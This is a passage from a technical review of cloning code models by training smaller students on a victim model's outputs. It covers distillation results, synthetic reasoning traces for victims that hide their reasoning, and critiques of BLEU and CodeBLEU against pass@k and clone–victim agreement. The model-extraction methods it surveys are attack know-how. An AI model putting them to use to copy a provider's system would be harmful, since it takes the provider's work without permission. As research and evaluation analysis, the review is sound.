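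The remaining gap was mostly in the hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 95.4% of easy problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.5%, but on hard problems the student solved only 18.0% and DeepSeek-R1 37.4%. A clone's average score can therefore be close to the victim's even when the clone does much worse on the problems for which people would most want a strong model.

In September 2026, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues reported an even stronger result in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They collected traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22,000 problems, excluding any that appeared in their tests. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model for three passes over 1.2 million traces, and a 550-billion-parameter model for one pass over 477,642. The table shows the scores before any further training.

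| Test | 30B before | 30B after | 550B before | 550B after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% | 72.6% | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| ICPC 2025, a university contest | 16.9% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| IOI 2025, a school olympiad | 21.7% | 46.7% | 45.5% | 50.7% | 55.3% |

The smaller model gained 53 points on LiveCodeBench Pro and matched its teacher. Most of the improvement came in the first pass through the data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for programs that pass their tests, then added a further 0.9 to 3.7 points. Without the teacher's traces, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the olympiad score only from 21.7% to 24.9%, so most of the gain came from the teacher's output.

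The larger model improved by only 2 to 5 points. It was trained on less data, but it also had less to learn, since it already beat the teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that starting from a better model was the surest way to get a good clone. The final scores support this, because the larger model finished ahead on all three tests, but copying helped most where the student started far behind.

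These are all task scores. Ficek and colleagues wanted a model that wins contests and had no reason to measure agreement. With scores of 70.7% and 69.5%, agreement could in principle be as low as about 40%.

### Coverage and starting model still matter

The newly successful students were trained and tested on competition problems, and their abilities don't extend far beyond them. Adding 356,000 C++ solutions to Ahmad and colleagues' Python data barely changed the 32-billion-parameter student's Python scores, but raised its score on a C++ olympiad test from 145.5 to 175.5.

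The limit is clearer when the clone works as a coding agent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, solves 38.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Ahmad and colleagues' comparison. On the agent tests in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), it averages 0.5%, while Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a similarly sized model built for terminal work, averages 26.0%.

Transfer in the other direction, from specialised code to general tests, also looks weak. *ScienceIDE* (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on GPT-5.6-sol's demonstrations of scientific coding. The model gained 3.1 points on HumanEval and 5.5 on a LiveCodeBench test of predicting a program's output. Each test set held at most 128 items, so the HumanEval gain is at most four problems.

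Copying can make a good starting model worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, on 80,000 answers from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Its score on one version of LiveCodeBench fell from 55.1% to 41.3%. The researchers attribute the drop to the difference in style between the two models. A reasoning trace mixes tokens that carry the content of the solution, such as code and numbers, with connecting phrases such as "wait" or "okay, let's see". They argue that when a student already has its own style, some of the training goes into replacing its phrases with the other model's, and the student loses some of its skill in the process.

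To test this, they let the teacher write the working parts of each trace and the student write the connecting phrases and the final answer. Training on these mixed traces raised the score to 62.9%. The explanation is incomplete, because the score was lowest, at 35.3%, when the student did all the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer. Mixing traces also requires the two models to take turns every few words, which is easy with open models but awkward through a commercial API. Ficek and colleagues saw no such drop, but they used fifteen times as many traces and a different teacher and student, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference matters.

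Other work also finds that the strongest teacher isn't always the best one. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training cybersecurity models, found that small students learned reliably from detailed traces but not from compressed ones. The students copied the short form without learning the steps the teacher had left out. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that the structure of a trace, including its backtracking and checking, matters much more than whether each step is right. This would help explain why Ahmad and colleagues' student learned so much from solutions that failed their tests.

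### When the victim hides its reasoning

These results depend on reasoning traces, but the APIs of the leading commercial models typically return the answer with at most a short summary of the reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether withholding traces protects a model from being copied. They trained a separate model to write a plausible trace from a question and its answer, using an open model's visible reasoning as examples. They then trained students on the victim's answers and these synthetic traces.

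The experiment used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as victim models. Only DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is visible, so the researchers could compare synthetic traces with real ones for that model. They trained each student on 10,000 questions about mathematics, science, programming and logic. The table gives the LiveCodeBench scores.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 13.1% |
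| DeepSeek-R1, answers only | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, answers with synthetic traces | 30.9% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, answers with real traces | 33.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, answers only | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, answers and summaries | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, answers with synthetic traces | 28.9% | 10.0% |

With GPT-5.4 mini as the victim, synthetic traces recovered most of the coding performance lost by training on answers alone, but neither student ended up better at coding than before training. With DeepSeek-R1 as the victim, synthetic traces raised Qwen's score to 2 points above its starting level, while Llama did slightly worse than with answers alone. The paper's claim to have transferred hidden reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini is based on results in other subjects. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen's score rose from 71.2% to 76.0% with synthetic traces for GPT-5.4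 mini's answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the synthetic traces use a mathematical style of reasoning that suits programming poorly, and that the answers don't follow the format LiveCodeBench expects. A further experiment supports the point about form. Removing the traces from only the coding examples raised Llama's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, from 20.7% to 51.2%, but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 10.0% to 5.3%. Dataset size may also matter. Even real traces gained Qwen only 4.3 points, and 10,000 examples is few by the standards of Ahmad and colleagues. But raising the number of queries to GPT-5.4 mini from 5,000 to 15,000 slightly lowered the coding score.

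Copying GPT-5.4 mini was the wrong way to get a better coding model in this setting. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on LiveCodeBench (74.9% against 66.9%), its real reasoning traces were freely available, and Qwen learned more from them. Synthetic traces would be worth generating only for a victim with hidden reasoning that was much stronger than any model that shows its reasoning.

*TraceForge* (Wang, October 2026), a follow-up, claims much larger effects. Wang trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 5,000 examples of agent coding and varied the source of the reasoning. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL, the student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+ when the traces were made by Zhang and colleagues' method and 59.2% when they were written in the style of its own model family. With answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, it scored 68.3% with family-style traces and 64.6% with Fable 5's own reasoning.

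The larger gap is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that style can help or harm a student. The smaller gap is too unreliable to show that invented reasoning teaches better than real reasoning. Wang ran each experiment once, and the score of the student trained on Fable 5's own reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training, then rose to 64.6%. Wang doesn't report the model's score before training, so the comparison doesn't show how much any of the students learned. Wang also offers the traces through a data service.

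If family-style traces do work, they will widen the gap between the student's task score and its fidelity to the victim. The student learns the victim's answers but reaches them by another model's reasoning, so on a new problem, where it has no answer to reproduce, it may make mistakes that the victim would not.

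## Where overlap scores mislead, and what running the code adds

BLEU counts shared runs of one to four tokens. CodeBLEU also gives extra weight to keywords such as `if`, and compares the two programs' syntax trees (how their parts nest inside one another) and data flow (which variables get their values from which others). Neither metric runs the program. Suppose a test set asks for the sum of the even numbers in a list and supplies this reference answer:

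```
def total_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Two clones answer the same request:

```
Clone E:  def total_even(nums):
              return sum(x for x in nums if x % 2 == 0)

Clone F:  def total_even(nums):
              total = 0
              for n in nums:
                  if n % 2 != 0:
                      total += n
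              return total
```

Clone E's program is correct and gets a BLEU score of 31. Clone F's program has one wrong operator, so it adds up the odd numbers instead, but it gets 89.

CodeBLEU does not solve the problem. Its tree comparison ignores the leaves of the tree, and its data-flow comparison records only which variables feed which (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020, *CodeBLEU*). Changing `==` to `!=` should affect neither. These two comparisons make up half of the score, so Clone F gets about 97 overall. The data-flow comparison does catch some other mistakes. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a function returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. BLEU is 95.47 and the trees match perfectly, but the data flow differs.

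In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) measured both failures on real programs. They scored 100 pairs of programs that behave identically, each pair a slow and a fast solution to the same problem. For comparison, they also scored pairs of solutions to different problems, and programs paired with a slightly edited copy that failed every test. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. CrystalBLEU is BLEU without the most common token sequences. CodeBERTScore passes both programs through a version of CodeBERT and compares the resulting vectors, so two different variable names can still match.

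| Metric | Same behaviour, different code | Different problems | Small edit, different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

All three metrics distinguish a solution to one problem from a solution to another, but they all score the broken copy above the working rewrite. The researchers chose the edited copies to expose this weakness, so the table doesn't show how often it matters for the mistakes models usually make.

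Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested CodeBLEU on a model's own mistakes. They asked Meta's LLM Compiler to turn compiled programs back into a higher-level form, then recompiled its output and checked whether the resulting program produced the right checksum. When the original programs had been compiled without optimisation, 338 of the outputs that compiled were right and 228 were wrong. The wrong ones scored slightly higher on CodeBLEU, averaging 0.85 against 0.84 for the right ones. With optimisation, the right ones averaged 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.75, and the correlation between CodeBLEU and correctness was 0.35. The relationship may be stronger for ordinary translation, because the test programs were randomly generated C, which looks little like code that people write, and the scores compared assembly code.

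### Why the published correlations disagree

Ren and colleagues reported that CodeBLEU agreed almost perfectly with human ratings. Ten people rated outputs from 1 to 5, and the correlation with CodeBLEU was 0.977 for writing Java from a description, 0.970 for translating Java to C# and 0.979 for fixing bugs. Later studies found much weaker agreement, mainly because they compared individual programs, while Ren and colleagues compared the average scores of whole systems.

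Each correlation in the 2020 paper therefore rests on very few systems, four for each of the first two tasks and three for bug fixing. With three systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so 0.979 is weak evidence. The systems also differed greatly in quality. On translation, their CodeBLEU scores ranged from 46 to 85, and one of the four "systems" was a group of human programmers. Almost any sensible metric can rank systems this far apart, and plain BLEU reached a correlation of 0.940 on translation.

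A high correlation between averages also doesn't show what level of quality a given score represents. All three bug-fixing systems scored above 90 on BLEU, yet their average human ratings were between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. A corrected function usually differs from the faulty one by only a few tokens, so a system could score well by returning the faulty code unchanged.

In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) compared metric scores with human ratings of individual answers from CoNaLa, the set of short Python solutions that Li and colleagues also used for testing. They report Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of answer pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. CodeBLEU scored 0.350, slightly below BLEU at 0.374, and CodeBERTScore scored 0.517. Ignoring ties, 0.350 means that CodeBLEU and the raters agreed on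 about two pairs in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

The figures are lower again when the standard is whether the program passes its tests. Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, found average coefficients of 0.253 for CodeBLEU, 0.225 for BLEU and between 0.209 and 0.243 for CodeBERTScore on the HumanEval problems in four programming languages. Part of the drop occurs because a test result has only two values. This creates many ties, so the standard version of the coefficient can't rise much above 0.7 even for a perfect metric. After allowing for that, CodeBLEU still ranks a passing program above a failing one for the same problem only about two times in three.

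It is less clear whether CodeBERTScore is an improvement. It beat CodeBLEU in all four languages in its creators' own HumanEval tests, and *MATCH* (2025) also reports higher coefficients for it, from 0.33 to 0.55 against 0.20 to 0.49. But Zhuo found CodeBLEU slightly better on average. None of these results is strong enough for either metric to replace running the code.

The high and low correlations are compatible. A much better system usually produces more correct programs and more that resemble the reference answers, so the averages move together. Within a single problem, however, resemblance is a poor guide to which program works. Averages can also hide differences between models. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) give the example of one model that scores 50 on every answer and another that scores 100 on half of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 50, but the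 second model solves half the problems and the first may solve none.

### How large a difference has to be

Evtikhiev and Sokolov also tested how large a difference between two average scores must be before it is meaningful. Programmers graded the CoNaLa answers of five models for helpfulness. The models included TranX, an older code generator, and Codex, an early OpenAI code model.

| Model | CodeBLEU | Human grade (0–100) |
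|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| TranX with extra pretraining | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX with extra pretraining and reranking | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 46.6 | 59.9 |

The first four models score within 3.4 CodeBLEU points of one another, although the human grade rises more than fourfold across them. CodeBLEU clearly separates only Codex from the others.

Five models are too few to establish a threshold for a reliable score difference, so the researchers built dozens of synthetic ones by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They checked whether each metric agreed with the graders on which model in a pair was better. On CoNaLa, no metric was reliable at the 95% level when the scores differed by less than five points. The threshold was two points on a second dataset of Python classes for Hearthstone cards. Five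 points is a minimum, because CodeBLEU still disagreed with the graders on 5.8% of pairs that were five to ten points apart. A small difference in scores doesn't show that two models are equally good. Where CodeBLEU found no significant difference, the graders disagreed with it in 81% of cases.

By these thresholds, the synthesis results of Li and colleagues suggest that training on the victim's answers helped, since their CodeT5 clone scored 24.84 and the control model 11.53. But the victim scored 27.51, and the reference-trained model, which started from CodeT5 too but learned from data from the same source as the test, scored 24.21. Both are within three points of the clone, so we can't tell from these scores which of the three is best or whether they are equally good. The three ways of prompting the victim produced clones that scored within 1.5 points of one another, too close to rank.

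The five-point threshold applies only roughly from one study to another. Codex scored 46.6 on CoNaLa in one study and text-davinci-003 scored 27.5 in the other, although both are large OpenAI models. The prompts, or the software that computed CodeBLEU, may have differed. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the metric and test set have the same names.

### Measuring correctness with pass@k

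A single test distinguishes Clone E from Clone F. Given the list `[1, 2]`, Clone E correctly returns 2, while Clone F returns 1.

The usual measure based on such tests is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs generated for a problem passes all its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, estimates it by generating n programs per problem, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass:

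pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections of k programs in which every program fails. The final score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a clone writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass. There are 45 ways to choose two programs, and in 21 of them both programs fail, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. For k = 1 the formula reduces to the share that pass, 0.30. Calculating pass@2 directly from that share underestimates it on average; here, 1 − 0.7² gives 0.51.

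Pass@1 is usually the most relevant figure for a clone meant to replace its victim, because users normally want the first answer to work. A high pass@10 may only mean that the clone produces varied attempts, one of which happens to be right.

Pass@k is now the standard measure for code generation, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Researchers still compute CodeBLEU, but often as a secondary measure. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for example, uses it to track training progress, because it changes more smoothly than a pass rate, but never to choose between models.

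Li and colleagues knew about pass@k and acknowledged that CodeBLEU can give a low score to equivalent code. They used CodeBLEU anyway, partly because other researchers commonly do. Their main objection to running the code was that many snippets lack clear inputs and outputs, which was also their objection to filtering answers with tests.

That objection is sound for much of their data. A Java method taken from a large project may depend on classes missing from the test item, and a Stack Overflow answer may use a variable that isn't defined in the question. But other items would have been easy to run. In one of their examples, the task is to decode a hex string, and checking the result takes one line of code.

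The objection explains why Li and colleagues couldn't test every item in their datasets, but they could have added a second test set of complete functions. HumanEval had been available since 2021, and by 2022 other researchers had translated it into 18 more programming languages. Li and colleagues rejected competition problems because the descriptions were too long for the clones and for prompts with several examples, but HumanEval's descriptions are much shorter.

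A better argument against pass@k is that the clones may have been too weak for it to be informative, but running the tests would still have shown whether the clone could write working functions at all and how far it was from the victim. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that small models can fail nearly every test, and that one failed program may be much easier to repair than another. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a HumanEval score of 12.0% for CodeT5+, a later relative of CodeT5 with the same 220 million parameters. That is about 20 of the 164 problems, enough for a rough comparison. A clone trained on 2,000 short snippets might solve far fewer, and a difference between one solved problem and three would mean little.

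A language model can also judge the code. Zhuo's judge, based on GPT-3.5, had an average correlation of 0.336 with test results, better than CodeBLEU's 0.253 but still weak. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that making a wrong program longer and look more complex can lead a judge to accept it.

### Agreement between clone and victim

Pass@k measures only the task score. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the clone's results with the victim's problem by problem.

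Take an invented example with 100 problems. The victim passes 80 of them and the clone 60.

| | Clone passes | Clone fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim passes | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Victim fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both pass 55 problems and both fail 15, so they agree on 70%. But two models whose successes were unrelated would also agree fairly often. With these pass rates, chance alone gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a pair of models achieves:

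κ = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. This pair could not reach 1 because their pass rates differ. Even if the clone failed every problem that the victim failed, they would agree on only 80% of problems, which gives a kappa of about 0.55.

Pass rates alone don't show which problems the clone fails. Here it fails 15 of the 20 problems that the victim failed (75%), but only 25 of the 80 that the victim solved (31%). That difference is useful to someone who wants to use the clone to find the victim's weak points. The five problems that only the clone solved raise its task score but lower its fidelity.

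A kappa above zero isn't evidence of copying, however, because all models tend to fail on hard problems. The control model is a fairer baseline. If it agreed with the victim as often as the clone does, after adjusting for any difference in pass rates, the victim's answers would have added nothing to the clone's fidelity by this measure.

Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and the competitive programming scores reported by Ahmad and colleagues and by Ficek and colleagues don't show it either. Those two later studies already ran the programs, so measuring agreement would need only the pass or fail result for each problem.

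Pass/fail agreement is still coarse, because two programs can fail the same problem for different reasons. A leap-year function that gets 1900 wrong and one that always returns `False` would count as agreeing. Dristi and Dwyer compared what programs return more closely using differential fuzzing, which automatically generates many inputs, runs two programs on each and records how often their outputs match. They used 2,000 inputs for single functions and 1,000 for complete programs, and checked by hand that the rules for generating inputs were valid. They compared reference solutions with altered versions, but the same method could compare a clone's program with its victim's. It would measure fidelity directly, because it needs no reference answer.

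The result would depend on the inputs. The faulty leap-year function and the correct one give different answers for only 3 years in every 400, so they agree on 99.25% of years. A clone that corrected the victim's mistake would therefore score almost the same as one that copied it. Counting the problems on which the two programs disagree on at least one input would reveal the difference, provided the inputs included a year such as 1900.

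When the code won't run, the copier can make more legitimate use of overlap metrics by scoring the clone's program against the victim's answer instead of the reference answer, since the question is then partly whether the two models write alike. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, tested a similar use on Java programs written by people. CodeBLEU ranked a plagiarised pair above an independently written one 84% of the time, close to the 86% for Dolos, a dedicated plagiarism detector. CodeBLEU's figure was 100% when the plagiarist had changed only comments and layout, but 70% when the plagiarist had replaced loops and conditions with equivalent ones. A clone with a low overlap score may therefore still have learned its victim's method and be expressing it in different code.

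## Synthesis, translation and summarisation compared

Li and colleagues used the same procedure for three coding tasks, so their results allow a comparison across tasks that single-task studies don't. The table gives the scores for their clones of text-davinci-003, in CodeBLEU for synthesis and translation and in BLEU for summarisation. The control model and the reference-trained model started from the same public model as the clone, and they report that all three learned from datasets of the same size.

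| Task | Starting model | Victim | Clone | Control | Reference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | CodeT5 | 27.51 | 24.84 | 11.53 | 24.21 |
| | CodeBERT | 27.51 | 18.61 | 9.41 | 17.09 |
| Translation | CodeT5 | 69.15 | 72.19 | 27.21 | 84.30 |
| | CodeBERT | 69.15 | 68.58 | 24.82 | 79.05 |
| Summarisation | CodeT5 | 12.90 | 17.72 | 17.25 | 18.95 |
| | CodeBERT | 12.90 | 14.09 | 12.20 | 14.87 |

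The victim and clone scores are the best from three ways of prompting. The synthesis queries probably came from XLCoST, which the paper's table lists, although the text gives CoNaLa.

The researchers repeated the experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo as the victim. It scored 24.11 on synthesis, 65.33 on translation and 12.2 on summarisation, and its clones scored 22.85, 67.40 and 16.51. The paper doesn't name the starting model for these clones, but it was presumably CodeT5, because the paper prints the CodeT5 results beside theirs.

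### The easiest task depends on the yardstick

A BLEU score for a summary and a CodeBLEU score for a program measure different things, so the raw scores don't show which task is easiest to copy. Dividing each clone's score by another model's score on the same task gives a fairer comparison, but the result depends on which other model is used.

| Yardstick | Clone | Synthesis | Translation | Summarisation |
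|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the victim's score | CodeT5 | 90% | 104% | 137% |
| | CodeBERT | 68% | 99% | 109% |
| | CodeT5, from gpt-3.5-turbo | 95% | 103% | 135% |
| Gain over the control model | CodeT5 | 115% | 165% | 3% |
| | CodeBERT | 98% | 176% | 15% |
| | CodeT5, from gpt-3.5-turbo | 98% | 148% | −4% |
| Share of the reference-trained model's score | CodeT5 | 103% | 86% | 94% |
| | CodeBERT | 109% | 87% | 95% |
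| | CodeT5, from gpt-3.5-turbo | 94% | 80% | 87% |

A user who wants to stop paying for the victim model needs to know the clone's score as a share of the victim's, which shows how much scores would change after the switch. By this measure, summarisation is the easiest task to copy and synthesis the hardest.

The gain over the control model matters to someone deciding whether to buy the victim's answers, since the public dataset already has free answers to the same inputs. Buying answers helped most on translation and hardly at all on summarisation, where the clone of gpt-3.5-turbo scored below the control.

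A company may also have no human-written examples of the kind of code it works with. The share of the reference-trained model's score that the clone reaches shows how well the victim's answers can replace such examples. The answers worked best as a replacement on synthesis and worst on translation.

On each measure, the tasks rank in the same order for all three clones. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the two CodeT5 clones share a control and a reference-trained model, and two of the three clones were copied from the same victim model.

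Li and colleagues report that the clones outscore the victim by 10.33% on average, and the survey by Yang and colleagues repeats the claim that a clone can outscore its victim. Recalculating from the table gives an average lead of 10.7% for the CodeT5 clones, which lead by 37% on summarisation and 4% on translation but trail by 10% on synthesis. Without summarisation, they trail by about 3% on average. The CodeBERT clones trail by 8% on average even with summarisation included.

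The CodeT5 clone's loss on synthesis is below Evtikhiev and Sokolov's five-point threshold, but the CodeBERT clone's loss of 8.9 points is above it and large enough to matter.

The average gain over the control on synthesis and translation is 140.3% for CodeT5 and 137% for CodeBERT. The paper gives CodeBERT's average as 170.8%, but that is the gain on translation averaged over both starting models. Another passage in the paper puts the average gain at about 57% for each model, because it divides the difference by the clone's score instead of the control's.

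### Why the control model did so badly on translation

The clone's gain over the control differs between tasks mainly because the control's score does. The CodeT5 control reached 91% of the reference-trained model's score on summarisation, 48% on synthesis and 32% on translation, while the clone reached between 86% and 103% on all three. A copier therefore gains most on tasks where the free answers are least like the answers in the test.

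The control may translate better than its score of 27.21 CodeBLEU suggests, because it was trained on XLCoST but tested on CodeXGLUE. *CodeGeeX* (2023) reports that CodeT5, also trained on XLCoST, scored 92.56 on XLCoST's own test items for translating Java snippets to C# and 87.79 for whole programs. Most of the gap between these scores and the control's probably reflects the change of dataset.

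The two datasets contain very different code. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) took its translation pairs from four open-source projects, including the search library Lucene, that their developers had ported from Java to C#. It paired methods with the same signature in both versions. XLCoST consists of solutions to programming exercises. According to *CodeTransOcean* (2023), the average training sample is about 59 tokens long in CodeXGLUE's translation set and 234 in XLCoST. The difference in length may have been smaller in Li and colleagues' experiments, because they translated single functions instead of whole programs.

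Faulty training data is a less likely cause. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that some XLCoST programs don't compile. Filtering these out left 266 of the 490 Java and C++ program pairs in the validation set. But CodeBLEU doesn't require code to compile, and CodeT5 still scored highly on XLCoST's own test.

The victim's answers alone didn't overcome the mismatch either. With plain prompts, the translation clone scored only 33% above the control, while the synthesis clone scored 103% above it and the summarisation clone 37% below. Translation leads on this measure only because the victim's answers became much better training data when the prompt included worked examples.

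### How much of a translation the input determines

A Java method largely determines its C# translation. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the class name, parameter name and error message stay the same. The main differences are that `super(args)` becomes `base(args)` and `!args.isEmpty()` becomes `args.Count > 0`. A request for a Python function leaves the author to choose the variable names, library calls and often the algorithm. Summaries can vary even more, because people can describe the same function in many ways.

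The reference-trained models' errors give a rough measure of how much the input leaves open, since these models have seen the test's style and should miss mainly what the input doesn't specify. CodeT5 scored 84.30 on translation, 24.21 on synthesis and 18.95 on summarisation. The metrics differ, and the synthesis model had much less data, but the order is as expected. Translation scores also vary with the target language. In the results *CodeGeeX* lists, CodeT5's translations of Java snippets scored 92.56 for C#, 74.59 for Python and 69.02 for PHP.

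This freedom helps explain why translation has the highest raw scores. It doesn't explain why translation comes last when the clone's score is measured as a share of the reference-trained model's score. If tight limits on the correct output were enough to make a task easy to copy, the clone should have come closest to the reference-trained model on translation.

Java and C# also share many keywords and symbols, so a model might score well by changing very little. Lu and colleagues tested this by submitting the Java input unchanged as the translation. It scored 18.54 BLEU and matched none of the reference answers exactly, while a trained CodeBERT model scored 79.92 BLEU and matched 59% of them. They don't give a CodeBLEU score for copying, so the result isn't directly comparable with the clones' scores, but it shows that shared text explains only a small part of a high score on this test.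 The overlap is still greater than in ordinary code, because the researchers discarded pairs with too few tokens in common.

Repetition in the test set is a bigger problem. Jiao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation*, trained CodeT5 on CodeXGLUE and found that 681 of the model's 1,000 test translations matched the reference exactly. More than a quarter of both the training and test sets followed a single pattern for handling HTTP requests. Only the name of the request type changed between these items, and the model translated them perfectly.

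The reference-trained model in the clone experiment had the same advantage. If it scored 100 on a quarter of the items, a clone that scored 52 on those items and matched it on the rest would finish 12 points behind, which is the gap in the table. Translation's last place on this measure may therefore reflect the reference-trained model's familiarity with one pattern. That pattern can't fully explain the effect of worked examples on the clone. Even if the examples had raised the clone's score on that quarter from 36 to 100, its total would have risen by only 16 points, less than half the actual increase.

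Overlap scores also count many tokens that are easy to get right. Jiao and colleagues checked how four models, including CodeT5 and CodeBERT, translated 100 Java functions into C++. The models translated keywords and identifiers correctly 98.5% of the time and library calls 86.25% of the time, but only 75.25% of the translations passed their unit tests. The clone's CodeBLEU score of 72.19 therefore doesn't show what share of its C# translations would work.

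### What the number of examples explains

The clones learned from about 2,000 answers for synthesis, 8,000 for summarisation and 10,000 for translation. These differences in dataset size can't directly explain the gain over the control or the share of the reference-trained model's score, because all three models in each comparison had equally large datasets. They could explain why clones score worst relative to the victim on synthesis, since the victim didn't learn from these datasets, and the synthesis clone improved with more queries.

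The CodeBERT clone came closer to the CodeT5 clone on tasks with more training examples, which also suggests that dataset size matters. CodeT5 can already generate text, but CodeBERT can only read it, so training has to build its decoder, the part that writes the output, from scratch. The CodeBERT clone reached 75% of the CodeT5 clone's score with 2,000 examples, 80% with 8,000 and 95% with 10,000. The reference-trained models show almost the same pattern, at 71%, 78% and 94%. The controls fit less well, because the CodeBERT control did relatively better on synthesis than on summarisation. Three tasks are also too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the task.

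Summarisation had four times as many queries as synthesis, so dataset size can't explain its tiny gain over the control. But dataset size may make the clone look closer to the reference-trained model than it should. The validation and test sets are the same size as those in the Python part of CodeSearchNet, which has 251,820 training examples. CodeBERT scored 19.06 BLEU when Lu and colleagues trained it on all of them, against 14.87 for the reference-trained CodeBERT in the clone experiment. The CodeBERT clone's score is 95% of the lower figure and 74% of the higher one. Some of that difference may come from the training set-up, because Lu and colleagues' CodeBERT also scored 6 points higher on translation with a dataset of about the same size.

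The starting models may also have seen test material before the experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk but conclude that the clones' abilities came mainly from the later training, because CodeT5 without any further training scored only 1.40 on synthesis, 4.38 on translation and 3.84 on summarisation. These scores are weak evidence, since a model that hasn't learned what a task requires can score badly even if it has seen the answers. CodeBERT couldn't be checked this way because it had no decoder, but its creators had trained it on functions and descriptions from CodeSearchNet, the source of the summarisation test. Such exposure would have helped the clone, the control and the reference-trained model alike, so it affects comparisons with the victim more than comparisons among the three.

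### Why the victim scores badly on summaries

The clone's 37% lead over the victim on summarisation reflects the victim's low score more than the clone's ability. The victim probably scored low because it tends to write long summaries, an explanation that two other studies support. *Automatic Code Summarization via ChatGPT* (2023) also found that ChatGPT did worse overall than trained CodeT5 and CodeBERT models on CodeSearchNet's Python functions, as measured by BLEU and two other overlap metrics.

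The second study, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), found that GPT-3.5's summaries of Java methods averaged 18.40 words, while human-written ones averaged 8.28. BLEU heavily penalises extra words, even accurate ones. An 18-word summary that contained an 8-word reference word for word would score only about 40.

Length can't be the only reason for a score as low as 12.90. The reference-trained model had learned how long the summaries should be and still scored only 18.95, because matching another person's wording is difficult.

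The clone may get a higher BLEU score than the victim on summarisation because it leaves out details. For a method that converts a number to a decimal type, GPT-3.5 wrote 26 words describing each step of the conversion. A model that Su and McMillan trained on GPT-3.5's summaries wrote "promotes a given Literal to a decimal type and returns the promoted Literal". The human reference had ten words. Su and McMillan also observed that GPT-3.5 was generally wordier than the clone. A small model that has learned the most common form of a summary but misses some details would produce summaries closer to a short reference, which would raise its BLEU score despite the missing details.

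Showing a large model the expected style can have a similar effect. *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026) included a small trained model's summary in the prompt when asking large models to summarise code. This improved all five automatic metrics for all four large models tested. The small model probably didn't understand the code better than the large ones, so its summaries may have helped mainly by showing them the length and wording of the reference answers.

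### What programmers prefer

Su and McMillan studied summarisation in much more depth. They asked GPT-3.5 for a one-sentence description of each of 2.15 million Java methods, removed about 20,000 answers that were empty or not in English, and trained models of several sizes on the rest. They then asked 15 programmers to compare summaries of 450 methods, without telling them where each summary came from.

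| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and the human-written reference | 80% | 18% |
| Clone and GPT-3.5 | 46% | 52% |
| Model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries and model trained on human-written ones | 71% | 24% |

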